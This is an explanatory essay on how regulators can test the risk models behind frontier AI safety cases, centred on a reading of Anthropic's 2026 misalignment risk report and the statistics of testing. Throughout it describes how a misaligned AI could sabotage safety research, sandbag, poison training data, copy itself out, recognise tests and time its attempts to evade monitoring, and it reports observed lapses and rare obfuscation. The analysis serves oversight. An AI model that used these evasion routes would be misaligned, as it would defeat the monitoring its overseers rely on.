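# How Regulators Can Test the Risk Models Behind Frontier AI Safety Cases

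## What a developer's risk model is and how it can be wrong

A risk model is the calculation or structured reasoning a firm uses to estimate, from evidence, how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Banks have used risk models for decades to estimate how much they could lose on their investments. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, now use them to estimate whether a system might help someone make a biological weapon or might sabotage the organisation that uses it. These estimates matter because a developer that rates such a risk as low will usually go on to train the system further, use it inside the company or sell access to it.

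A supervisor is a public body with continuing authority to examine a firm and require changes. When a firm reports that a risk is low, the supervisor has to decide whether to believe it. The firm knows far more than the supervisor because it built the AI system, ran the tests and wrote the reasoning. It also gains if the supervisor agrees, because it can then release the system earlier or use cheaper safeguards. The supervisor's task is validation, which means checking whether a risk model is fit for the decision based on it. An imprecise model can still be fit. For example, an estimate that might be off by a factor of two is good enough if the firm would make the same decision either way. A false pass occurs when the supervisor clears a faulty model.

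Private reviewers also do this kind of checking, but without a supervisor's powers. In October 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of a risk report by the developer Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that METR worked only from the company's internal report, and that Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, but a supervisor would not have needed its permission to publish.

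The best-studied risk model is the one behind a bank's value-at-risk figure. A bank that reports a one-day value-at-risk of $10 million at the 99 percent level is claiming that on 99 trading days out of 100 it will lose less than $10 million on the shares, bonds and currencies it holds. One common way to get the figure is to calculate what today's holdings would have gained or lost on each of the past 500 trading days and take roughly the fifth-worst result. If those 500 days were calm, the figure will be low even if the next month is rough. Banks also have a reason to prefer low figures. From the late 1990s, supervisors in many countries let large banks use their own value-at-risk models to work out how much capital they had to hold against trading losses. Capital is expensive, and a lower figure meant holding less of it.

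Still, the bank's claim can be checked, because it includes a number and a time period. After a year of about 250 trading days, anyone with the bank's records can count the days on which it lost more than $10 million and see whether there were two or three, as predicted, or fifteen. Comparing a model's past predictions with what happened is called backtesting. A developer's estimate of catastrophic risk can seldom be tested so directly.

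### Safety cases

Developers tend to present their estimates inside a safety case, a document that argues step by step, from evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Carmakers, hospitals and the managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to AI developers, arguing that they should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

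A safety case consists of claims, evidence and argument, and people tend to leave out the argument. Suppose a developer claims that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, and the evidence is that the system failed a set of hacking exercises. The developer still has to argue that the exercises resemble real attacks, that the testers tried hard enough to bring out the system's full ability, and that a criminal with more time would do no better. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for attaching evidence directly to a claim like this, with no argument in between. An examiner who sees only a claim and a score has no reasoning to challenge.

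The risk model is the part of a safety case's argument that leads to an estimate of danger. A safety case can also contain other material, such as descriptions of the system and records of who approved what. A safety case is worthless if it only rubber-stamps a decision already made, which safety engineers call "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues think AI developers risk producing such documents when they write the case after the system is finished, because safety cases in older industries are meant to change the design while there is still time.

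### The misalignment argument in Anthropic's August 2026 report

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI systems, published a risk model explicit enough to examine piece by piece. It takes up one section of Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) and is structured as a safety case, with eight numbered claims and evidence under each.

The section deals with misalignment, which is when an AI system acts on aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic worries that such a system, given wide access inside an organisation, might tamper with the organisation's work or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research, and so make a later catastrophe more likely. The assessment covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased, slightly more capable system that Anthropic calls Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous rating. *Anthropic's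 August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the document for security specialists, identifies this change as one of the main developments.

The quantity that Anthropic sets out to estimate is expected catastrophic harm, meaning the size of the harm weighted by its probability, after safeguards have stopped what they can. Write H for that quantity. The first step divides it by origin and route:

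H(total) = H(covered) + H(uncovered) + H(engineered)

Covered harm comes from misalignment that emerged by itself during training and causes damage through one of eight listed pathways. In two of them, the AI system undermines safety research, either by holding back effort on all of it or by sabotaging particular projects. In two more, it helps a future misaligned system by planting hidden weaknesses in code or by poisoning training data. In another two, it escapes control by copying itself to outside computers or by running unauthorised on Anthropic's own. Of the last two, one runs through other well-funded AI developers and the other through major governments. Uncovered harm also comes from misalignment that emerged by itself, but through a pathway that is not on the list. Engineered harm comes from misalignment that a person or another AI system put there on purpose.

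Anthropic then divides the covered harm by what it knows of the misalignment and how widely it shows:

H(covered) = H(known) + H(pervasive) + H(context)

Known misalignment is the sort that staff have already seen. The other two terms stand for severe misalignment that nobody has detected. It is pervasive if it affects behaviour across a wide range of situations, and context-dependent if only particular inputs set it off. Each term is in turn a product. For known misalignment:

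H(known) = P(known) × S(known) × F(known)

P is the probability that this type of misalignment exists, S is the harm it would cause if nothing intervened, and F is the probability that safeguards fail to prevent that harm. The same three factors apply to the other two types. Anthropic supports most of these factors with a separate claim for each, stated in words.

| Type of misalignment | P: does it exist? | S: how much harm? | F: do safeguards fail? |
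|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High (already observed) | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, for P and S together (Claim 4) | See left | Low (Claim 5) |

Since Anthropic has already observed misaligned behaviour, the first row depends on the harm being small and the safeguards working. Anthropic attributes the bad behaviour it has seen to AI systems trying too hard to finish a task, with no further aim. The second row depends almost entirely on the claim that no system with pervasive, severe and undetected misalignment exists, because Anthropic calls it only "somewhat likely" that the safeguards would hold against one.

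Anthropic gives four reasons for that claim. First, earlier Claude systems trained in similar ways showed no severe pervasive misalignment. Second, when its researchers deliberately trained systems to be misaligned, the results were not subtle. Third, the company thinks its actual training processes are unlikely to cause misalignment. Fourth, it looked for misalignment in the finished systems and found none that was severe. Anthropic judges that the first and fourth reasons each make hidden misalignment "unlikely", the second and third each make it "somewhat unlikely", and all four together make it "very unlikely".

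Claim 5 includes a separate argument about the safeguards. For harms that Anthropic could still reverse, the argument is that an AI system trying to cause harm would probably make more than one attempt, and many of those attempts would happen where monitoring software is running. The monitoring would therefore catch at least one, and staff would step in before the damage was done.

Anthropic discusses the two terms outside the covered harm more briefly. Claim 7 is that the list of pathways is sufficient, and the main support is that Anthropic thought carefully and found no others. Claim 8 is that deliberately engineered misalignment is a low risk, because a saboteur would have to get past the company's monitoring and would have little motive to try.

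### How much rests on Claim 1

Claim 1 is that the AI systems are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. More depends on it than on any other claim, but it does not appear in the table. Anthropic defines a covert capability as an ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that the company uses to judge and control the system, by reasoning, planning or acting against the developer's wishes without leaving traces that anyone would notice.

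Several of the other claims take the form "we looked and did not find it". How far that should reassure anyone depends on how often a search would miss the thing if it were there. Bayes' rule gives the relation. If p is the probability of severe hidden misalignment before the search, and m is the probability that a search would miss it, then after an unsuccessful search the probability is

(p × m) ÷ (p × m + 1 − p)

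on the simplifying assumption that the search never raises a false alarm. Some invented numbers show the effect. Let p be 5 percent. If the AI system is poor at concealment, the search might miss the problem 2 percent of the time, and coming up empty brings the probability down to about 0.1 percent. If the system is good at concealment and the search misses it 80 percent of the time, the probability comes down only to about 4 percent. The staff did the same search and saw the same nothing, and the answers are some forty times apart.

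This difference then affects the rest of the model. The figures below are also invented and do not come from Anthropic. A full catastrophe counts as 1, and the last column shows what happens to each term if Claim 1 is false.

| Type of misalignment | If Claim 1 is true: P × S × F | Harm per 10,000 | If Claim 1 is false: P × S × F | Harm per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 × 0.001 × 0.1 | 1 | 1 × 0.001 × 0.5 | 5 |
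| Unknown, pervasive | 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 2 | 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 160 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 | 5 |
| Total | | 4 | | 170 |

An ordinary mistake would matter much less. If Anthropic had put the chance of safeguards failing against known misalignment at 10 percent and the truth were 20 percent, the first row would double, but the total would only go from 4 to 5 and few decisions would change. A mistake about Claim 1 raises the total more than fortyfold. It raises four factors at once, because an AI system that can hide from the people testing it can probably hide from the monitoring as well.

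Even modest doubt about Claim 1 matters. Someone who gives it a 90 percent chance of being true should expect harm of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 170, or about 21 per 10,000, five times the figure for someone with no doubts. On these numbers, once the doubt passes about 2 percent, most of the expected harm comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is wrong. A supervisor with limited time would do better to test Claim 1 than to refine the other factors.

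Anthropic acknowledges this dependence. The first limitation it lists is that its AI systems might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. The others are that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as systems grow, that systems might recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. In an April 2026 assessment of an earlier system, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the system's capacity for deception was great enough to invalidate the evidence, though it had seen active obfuscation in rare cases with previous versions. Mythos 5.1, a successor to the systems in the August assessment, gives more cause for concern because it is among the most capable that Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing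 covert side tasks. The company's monitoring found no sandbagging (performing below real ability in a test) and no long-running deception by Mythos 5.1, but this result is reassuring only if Claim 1 holds.

Feakins and colleagues have a more general objection to this kind of argument. Aircraft engineers test engines, for instance by firing birds into them, but they argue that an aircraft is safe by pointing to the design decisions that made a crash unlikely, rather than to the absence of crashes in testing. A safety case based mainly on not finding problems lacks that support from design. Anthropic has some of it in the argument about its training processes, but Anthropic rates that argument as making hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

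### Five kinds of model error

Model error is any difference between a risk model's estimate and the true risk. It can come from wrong inputs, wrong structure, an omitted danger, faulty execution or deliberate distortion. It helps to distinguish these because a check that finds one kind may miss another. The Anthropic model provides an example of each.

A risk model's inputs are the evidence it uses. Much of Anthropic's evidence comes from observing how AI systems behave in tests. That evidence is misleading if a system can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic concedes its AI systems may have more of this ability than its researchers think, and that its methods for measuring it are imperfect. A system might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform,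 either on a person's instructions or by itself. One possible motive is to improve its chances of being released or to attract less monitoring. Missing evidence is an input error too. When Anthropic published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of one cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5. Any of these errors could make the risk estimate too low even if the formula is correct.

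A structural error is a mistake in how the parts of a risk model fit together. The step from two "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely" findings to a "very unlikely" conclusion is sound if the four lines of support are largely independent of each other. They are not entirely independent, because the argument from earlier Claude systems assumes that severe misalignment in them would have come to light, which is Claim 1 again, and the assessment of the finished systems relies on much the same assumption. Together, the four findings therefore support the conclusion less strongly than four independent findings would.

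The reasoning about repeated attempts has a similar weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that monitoring has a 20 percent chance of catching any single attempt and that the AI system makes ten. If the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. Now suppose that the system can tell which of its activities Anthropic is monitoring and times its attempts to avoid detection, so that the chance per attempt is 2 percent. The chance of catching at least one of the ten is then about 18 percent. The first calculation is valid only if the system's timing is unrelated to the monitoring, which is not the case for the systems one would worry about most.

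Anthropic could have structured its argument differently. The corresponding section of its February 2026 *Risk Report*, titled "Sabotage", began with prior expectations about AI systems, based on earlier systems and the incentives in training, and then turned to the alignment assessment. By August, the first claim was about covert capabilities. Arranging similar evidence differently can change how much weight the same doubt receives, and a supervisor who sees only the latest version may not notice that Anthropic had a choice.

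Omitted dangers are harder to find, because checking the terms in an equation won't reveal a missing one. Anthropic's equation does include a symbol for harm that its eight pathways don't cover, but the company's estimate of that harm rests on its failure to think of a ninth pathway. A possible ninth is an AI system tampering with the control software of an electricity company that had deployed it. The two pathways outside Anthropic concern other AI developers and major governments, so this case would not obviously fit any of the eight. Anthropic might reply that such an act would be less than catastrophic, or that the same safeguards would catch it. Either reply might be right, but each would be a new argument and would need its own evidence.

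Execution errors happen when the model is reasonable but the firm does not do what the model assumes. The chain under Claim 5 needs monitoring to be switched on where the AI systems work. Yet in one lapse that Anthropic disclosed in the same report, listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, unrestricted agents (AI systems acting on their own over many steps) had access to sensitive resources and no monitoring. Mowshowitz also lists training in which graders scored the systems' written reasoning. That lapse bears on Claim 1, because rewarding a system for reasoning that looks good may teach it to write such reasoning, which would make monitors that read it less informative. Lapses can also last a long time. In the biology section of the report, which uses a separate risk model, an eleven-month gap led the company to downgrade the verdict it had given itself in February, according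 to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Detection can be slow in misalignment cases too. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress, Anthropic said that the earliest of a series of incidents went unnoticed for about three months.

The last kind is deliberate shading, in which a firm picks, from among judgements it could defend, those that give the answer it wants. Anthropic's model leaves plenty of room for this, because someone has to decide whether a line of evidence makes misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", where one pathway ends and another begins, and on what date the assessment closes. This assessment closed on 15 July 2026, before the company released Claude Opus 5. A firm with something to hide could choose a closing date that leaves it out. The misalignment rating moved in the direction that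 hurts Anthropic, and the company published its own lapses, which is some evidence against shading here. But an outsider could not rule it out by reading the document, because shaded and honest judgements look alike. Shading can be detected, if at all, when many judgements lean in the same direction.

### Two kinds of opacity

A supervisor that does not understand a bank's value-at-risk model can demand the list of holdings, the price history and the formula, and run the calculation on its own computers. It will either get the same $10 million or find out why its result differs. The work may take months and need specialists, but the difficulty is in understanding the bank's reasoning, and access to these materials resolves most of it.

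Access to Anthropic's files would resolve less than access to the bank's. To redo the argument for Claim 3, a supervisor would have to read four bodies of evidence and judge how unlikely they make hidden misalignment. Two competent people could do that in good faith and disagree, and no calculation would show which of them was mistaken. A supervisor can ask for the reasons behind each judgement and check whether the firm judges similar evidence in similar ways, but it cannot reproduce the result the way it can reproduce the bank's.

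The other kind of opacity is in the AI system that the safety case describes. Anyone can read the terms of a share or a bond, which is a contract, but a frontier AI system is a vast collection of numbers adjusted by training, and nobody, including its developer, can tell from them how it will behave in every new situation. Anthropic ran into this problem in its August report, where it was less confident about Model 2 than about the systems in its earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) took this as a sign that the company finds its own AI systems hard to understand.

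What a supervisor should ask for depends on the kind of opacity. More disclosure helps with the first kind, and so with structural errors, lapses in execution and, to a degree, shading. It helps much less with the second, because a developer could hand over every file it has and still not know whether Claim 1 is true. To make progress on the second kind, someone has to learn something new about the AI system.

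OpenAI cites the second kind of opacity as a reason for modesty about safety cases in general. In guidelines for safer training published on 29 September 2026, it called safety cases "an aspirational north star we are building towards" and said that the complexity that emerges at each new level of AI capability made it hard for them to be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which an AI system attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well, and address alignment training, containment and monitoring.

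Several of the measures would help someone checking a risk model. OpenAI recommends storing the transcripts of AI agents in a form no one can alter, which would let an examiner establish what happened in an incident. It wants developers to track whether AI systems recognise when they are being tested and to set thresholds at which training stops, which directly addresses the input problem in Anthropic's model. It also advises against letting automated graders see a system's step-by-step reasoning, a practice Mowshowitz found among Anthropic's lapses. But the guidelines do not cover the use of a finished system, either inside the company or by customers, and most of the pathways in Anthropic's model involve such use.

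By 18 November OpenAI had gone further and introduced safety cases among other new processes, according to its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company reported that an AI system now needs a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. The post names two bodies that may examine the resulting decisions, OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, neither of which is a supervisor.

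## How much a passed test can prove

Suppose a supervisor applies the same test to 1,000 risk models, of which 100 are faulty. The test catches 60 percent of the faulty models and passes 95 percent of the sound ones, so 40 faulty models and 855 sound ones pass. A model that passes has about a 4.5 percent chance of being faulty, roughly half the 10 percent chance it had before the test. A fail changes that chance more. Sixty faulty models and 45 sound ones fail, so a model that fails has a 57 percent chance of being faulty.

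How informative a pass is depends on the likelihood ratio:

P(pass | faulty) ÷ P(pass | sound)

P(pass | faulty) is the probability of a pass if the model is faulty. Dividing it by P(pass | sound), the probability of a pass if the model is sound, gives a ratio of 0.40 ÷ 0.95 here, or about 0.42. Multiplying the odds of a fault before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a pass, so odds of 1 to 9 become about 1 to 21. A pass is strong evidence that the model is sound if the ratio is near zero, and no evidence if the ratio is 1, however expensive the test was.

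Both rates matter, but people who report test results often give only one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this point about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke an AI system into harmful behaviour. If a method of attack works on 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones, resisting it once cuts the odds that a system is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If the method works on 90 percent of both, resisting it is no evidence that the system is acceptable. Testers usually publish the attack success rate, which is the same in both cases.

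A supervisor seldom knows how often its tests catch a fault. Statisticians can calculate this in advance for a bank's backtest, but for most other tests somebody has to plant known faults and count how many the examiners find. Until somebody does, the 60 percent in the example is a guess.

### Tests that the subject can recognise

The catch rate falls if the firm that built a risk model knows which cases the supervisor will ask about and adjusts the model to suit. It also falls if an AI system being tested can recognise the test itself, an ability called evaluation awareness, which researchers have begun to measure. In the example, once the catch rate has fallen to 5 percent, faulty and sound models pass equally often, so a pass leaves the chance of a fault at 10 percent. If the catch rate falls to zero, a pass raises the chance slightly, to 10.5 percent, because only sound models ever fail.

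*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a far more reassuring result, which holds only if a misaligned AI misbehaves as often in tests as in use. A company starts with even odds that its coding assistant is misaligned, and assumes that a misaligned one would plant a security hole in 1 percent of its tasks. It runs the assistant through 1,000 tests and finds no deliberate holes. A misaligned assistant would pass them all with probability 0.99^1000, so the odds of misalignment drop below 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that can tell tests from use, and behaves well only in tests, will pass all 1,000 as surely as an aligned one. In that case the odds stay even, and another 1,000 tests would not change them.

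This can happen even in a system without intentions. Kovařík and colleagues recount an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The experimenters wanted to keep out fast-copying organisms, so they checked the copying rate during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to copy themselves quickly at all other times.

### Tests that share a weakness

Running several tests may make up for the weakness of a single one. If three tests each have the rates in the first example, and their errors are independent, a model that passes all three has a 0.8 percent chance of being faulty. The supervisor gets this figure by multiplying the three likelihood ratios.

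Now suppose that 25 of the 100 faulty models have a flaw that none of the three tests can detect, and that each test catches 80 percent of the other 75. Each test still catches 60 of the 100 faulty models, the same individual detection rate as before. But about 26 faulty models remain among the roughly 800 that pass all three tests, so the chance that a passing model is faulty is 3.2 percent, four times what the multiplication gave. More tests that can't detect this flaw would still miss those 25 models.

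Tests of AI systems share several weaknesses. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists assumptions that must hold before a pass can support a claim of safety. The evaluators must have thought of every relevant threat, chosen practice tasks that any dangerous system could complete, and drawn out the system's full ability. If the system is holding back, twenty tests can all be wrong for that one reason. Kaur reaches the same limit through information theory, finding that if a system infers that it is being tested and adopts a single strategy in response, all the results together carry no more information than that strategy lets through.

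Software engineers met this problem decades ago, when they tried to make very reliable programs by having separate teams write three versions and letting the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for any programmer to handle correctly.

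A clean test record also cannot establish that versions fail independently when failures are rare. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the engineers would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of roughly a thousand.

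### The limit on rare events

Even a single test with no blind spots can prove little about rare events. If a failure has probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 ÷ n

After n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Three hundred clean trials are therefore enough to claim a rate below 1 in 100, while a claim of one in a million needs about three million. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean run this long would happen at most 5 percent of the time. The probability that the rate is below the bound is a different quantity, which also depends on what one believed before the test.

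Kaur's calculations show that a passed test is much stronger evidence about common harms than about rare ones. Suppose a system gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of a public benchmark called AdvBench. When a harm rate of 1 in 100 is compared with half that rate, the likelihood ratio is about 0.07, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. When the rates are 1 in 1,000 and half that, the ratio is 0.77, so the same result provides very little evidence. Kaur compared eight sets of tests with this standard and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

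It is easier for a developer to run an AI system three million times than for a carmaker to crash three million cars, but the bound holds only for independent trials that resemble real use. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), an audit of reported results, found that developers' zeros seldom came from such trials. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google, in its Gemini report, allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the task.

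What counts as a trial can greatly change the upper bound on a system's success rate. Suppose a developer makes 30 attempts at each of ten dangerous tasks and the system fails every time. If these are treated as 300 independent trials, the upper bound is below 1 percent. But if a system that can't do a task on the first attempt usually can't do it on the thirtieth either, the developer has something closer to ten trials, and the upper bound is about 26 percent. If the developer reports "0 percent" without the number of trials, a supervisor can't calculate a bound.

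### Very reliable software

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, took their example from aviation, where a critical system's probability of failure during a ten-hour flight might have to be no higher than one in a billion. Observing a single failure would take over a million years on average with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Engineers could rarely afford to test more than ten. Testing would still take too long if engineers fixed faults as they appeared. Extrapolating from six real programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

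Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief and updates it on the evidence. Someone who begins with no view about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing should give it a 50 percent chance of running for another t hours without failing. This person would therefore have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failure before giving it even odds of lasting another billion. Someone who gives a program even odds of lasting a million hours after testing it for only 1,000 must have more or less believed that it would last that long before the test began.

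They doubted that anyone could justify such a belief from past successes. If a development method has worked all n times it was tried, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it works the next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After five successes, that is 6 in 7, or 86 percent. Anthropic argues this way from its earlier Claude systems, and its conclusion that they make hidden misalignment "unlikely" is about as strong as a short record can support. The formula also applies only if the new system resembles the old ones.

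Many engineers took these results to mean that no software could ever be shown to fail less often than about once in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini replied that they had set no such limit. What one can prove depends on the system and the evidence, and faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. But the testing equipment could be faulty, and so could whatever decides that an output was correct. Another program would usually have to judge three million AI outputs, and it would count any harmful output it couldn't recognise as a trial without failure.

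### How far prior evidence helps

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and ignoring this makes the testing burden heavier than necessary. An ordinary Bayesian calculation can use this knowledge, but it needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can defend. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) helped develop an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they can justify, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the failure rate is below this target." The method then uses whichever prior belief compatible with that statement gives the worst answer.

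Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car is at least as safe, the 3 ÷ n rule requires 275 million miles without a fatality. Now let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the car meets a stricter engineering goal, ε, and let p be the human rate. In the worst case, the car either just meets the goal or is just worse than a human driver, and after n clean miles the assessor's confidence is

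θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

If the goal is a car 100 times safer than a human driver, an assessor who is already 90 percent confident that the car meets it needs 69 million miles of evidence, and one who is only 10 percent confident needs 476 million. A strong prior belief reduces the required mileage by a factor of four, which is useful but doesn't close a gap of several orders of magnitude. No number of clean miles can support a claim stricter than the original goal.

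The 90 percent also needs justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it might rest on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify separately from the machine-learning parts. An AI developer would need a safeguard that is equally easy to verify. Good behaviour in earlier tests is no substitute, because the developer would then be counting the same evidence twice.

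Each new version needs further testing, and frontier developers release one every few months. Suppose the first version of a car has driven the 69 million miles. If the assessor is 99 percent confident that the second version is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles. At 80 percent confidence it needs about 170 million, more than the first version did, because the assessor has replaced a strong belief about the car with a weaker belief about how the two versions compare. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which 1,000 clean scenarios in an old setting raise confidence about a new one from 84 to 90 percent. Confidence then levels off at a value that depends on the prior beliefs.

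These calculations still assume independent trials. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) warns that small departures from independence can change the results considerably. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), if the prior evidence is weak and the trials may be correlated, a cautious assessor's confidence can eventually fall as trials without failures accumulate. A long series of successes could also mean that the trials are mostly repeating each other.

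Another reply is to claim less at the start. Test flights can't show that an aircraft type will survive hundreds of millions of flights, but *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that a regulator only needs confidence about the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. If those months go well, they become evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet. A supervisor could limit an AI system's early use in the same way. This would work for failures that show up early and do limited damage, but it would work badly for a system that behaves well until it has wide access, or one whose first failure is catastrophic.

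Littlewood and Strigini also mention a way to avoid needing such strong evidence. British nuclear power guidelines barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate protection. An AI regulator could similarly refuse to credit any one safeguard with more reliability than its developer can demonstrate.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

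So far the reasoning that connects the evidence to the risk has been taken for granted. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a risk is really giving the risk on the condition that the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A report that puts a risk at one in a million has estimated only P(X | A), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it does. The sound case then adds about 1 in a million to the total risk, and the flawed case adds 10 in a million. The total is about 11 times the reported figure, mostly because of the possible flaw. Improving the calculation until it gives one in a billion would lower the total only from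 about 11 in a million to about 10 in a million.

The earlier calculation about Claim 1 in Anthropic's model used the same formula, combining a low estimate with a much higher one in case the claim was false. The correction matters most when the stated risk is tiny. If a developer reports a 10 percent risk, a small chance that the argument is flawed makes little difference to the estimate.

To check whether 1 percent is a reasonable figure, Ord and colleagues looked at several kinds of evidence. One study, which corrected for how closely journals check their papers, estimated that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers should be retracted. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Nobody has measured the error rate for AI safety cases. But safety cases are long and new, and rest on judgements that no one can recalculate,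 so it would be surprising if they were much more reliable.

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York started up, physicists calculated that the chance of it destroying the Earth through an exotic form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3 percent, far higher than the calculated risk. The argument did have a flaw. It relied on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody would have been around to observe the alternative. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this. Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, which shows that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

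The obvious objection is that P(X | not A) is itself a guess, because people can know that an argument is flawed without knowing how dangerous the world is. The result depends heavily on the number chosen. The possibilities below assume a stated risk of one in a million and a 1 percent chance of a flaw.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk, per million |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 101 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 |
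| 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Ord and colleagues accept that this term is the hardest to estimate. In reply to a similar complaint, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough expert judgements are unavoidable wherever someone has to choose, since doing nothing is also a choice. That is true, but it doesn't make the guess any better, and a supervisor that used such a guess to put the total risk at 11 in a million would be claiming a precision it doesn't have.

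The total risk still can't be less than P(X | not A) × P(not A). If a firm claims a total risk of one in a million, and its argument has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the claim implies that the risk would be below 1 in 10,000 even if the argument were flawed. The supervisor can ask the firm to justify the 1 in 10,000 figure without producing its own estimate. If the firm can't justify it, the supervisor should not rely on the one in a million.

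Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since no safety argument is certain. Ord and colleagues answer that dropping a pencil could not plausibly destroy the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. An AI system with wide access to a developer's computers differs because the developer's own risk model lists ways it could cause a catastrophe.

A firm can reduce the risk from a flawed argument by adding a second argument. If each has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. Physicists did something like this for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate, that black holes which failed to evaporate would probably keep an electric charge, and that if stable, neutral ones could quickly consume the Earth, similar ones made by cosmic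 rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. Each argument covers the case where the ones before it are wrong. Two arguments about an AI system would not do this if both assumed that the system can't hide its abilities, because both would fail if it could.

Ord and colleagues also recommend checking what an argument predicts about smaller, more common disasters. A supervisor can't wait to see whether a one-in-a-million catastrophe happens, but the same risk model may imply how often monitoring should miss a minor incident, and the supervisor can count those misses.

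## Comparing a model's predictions with what happened

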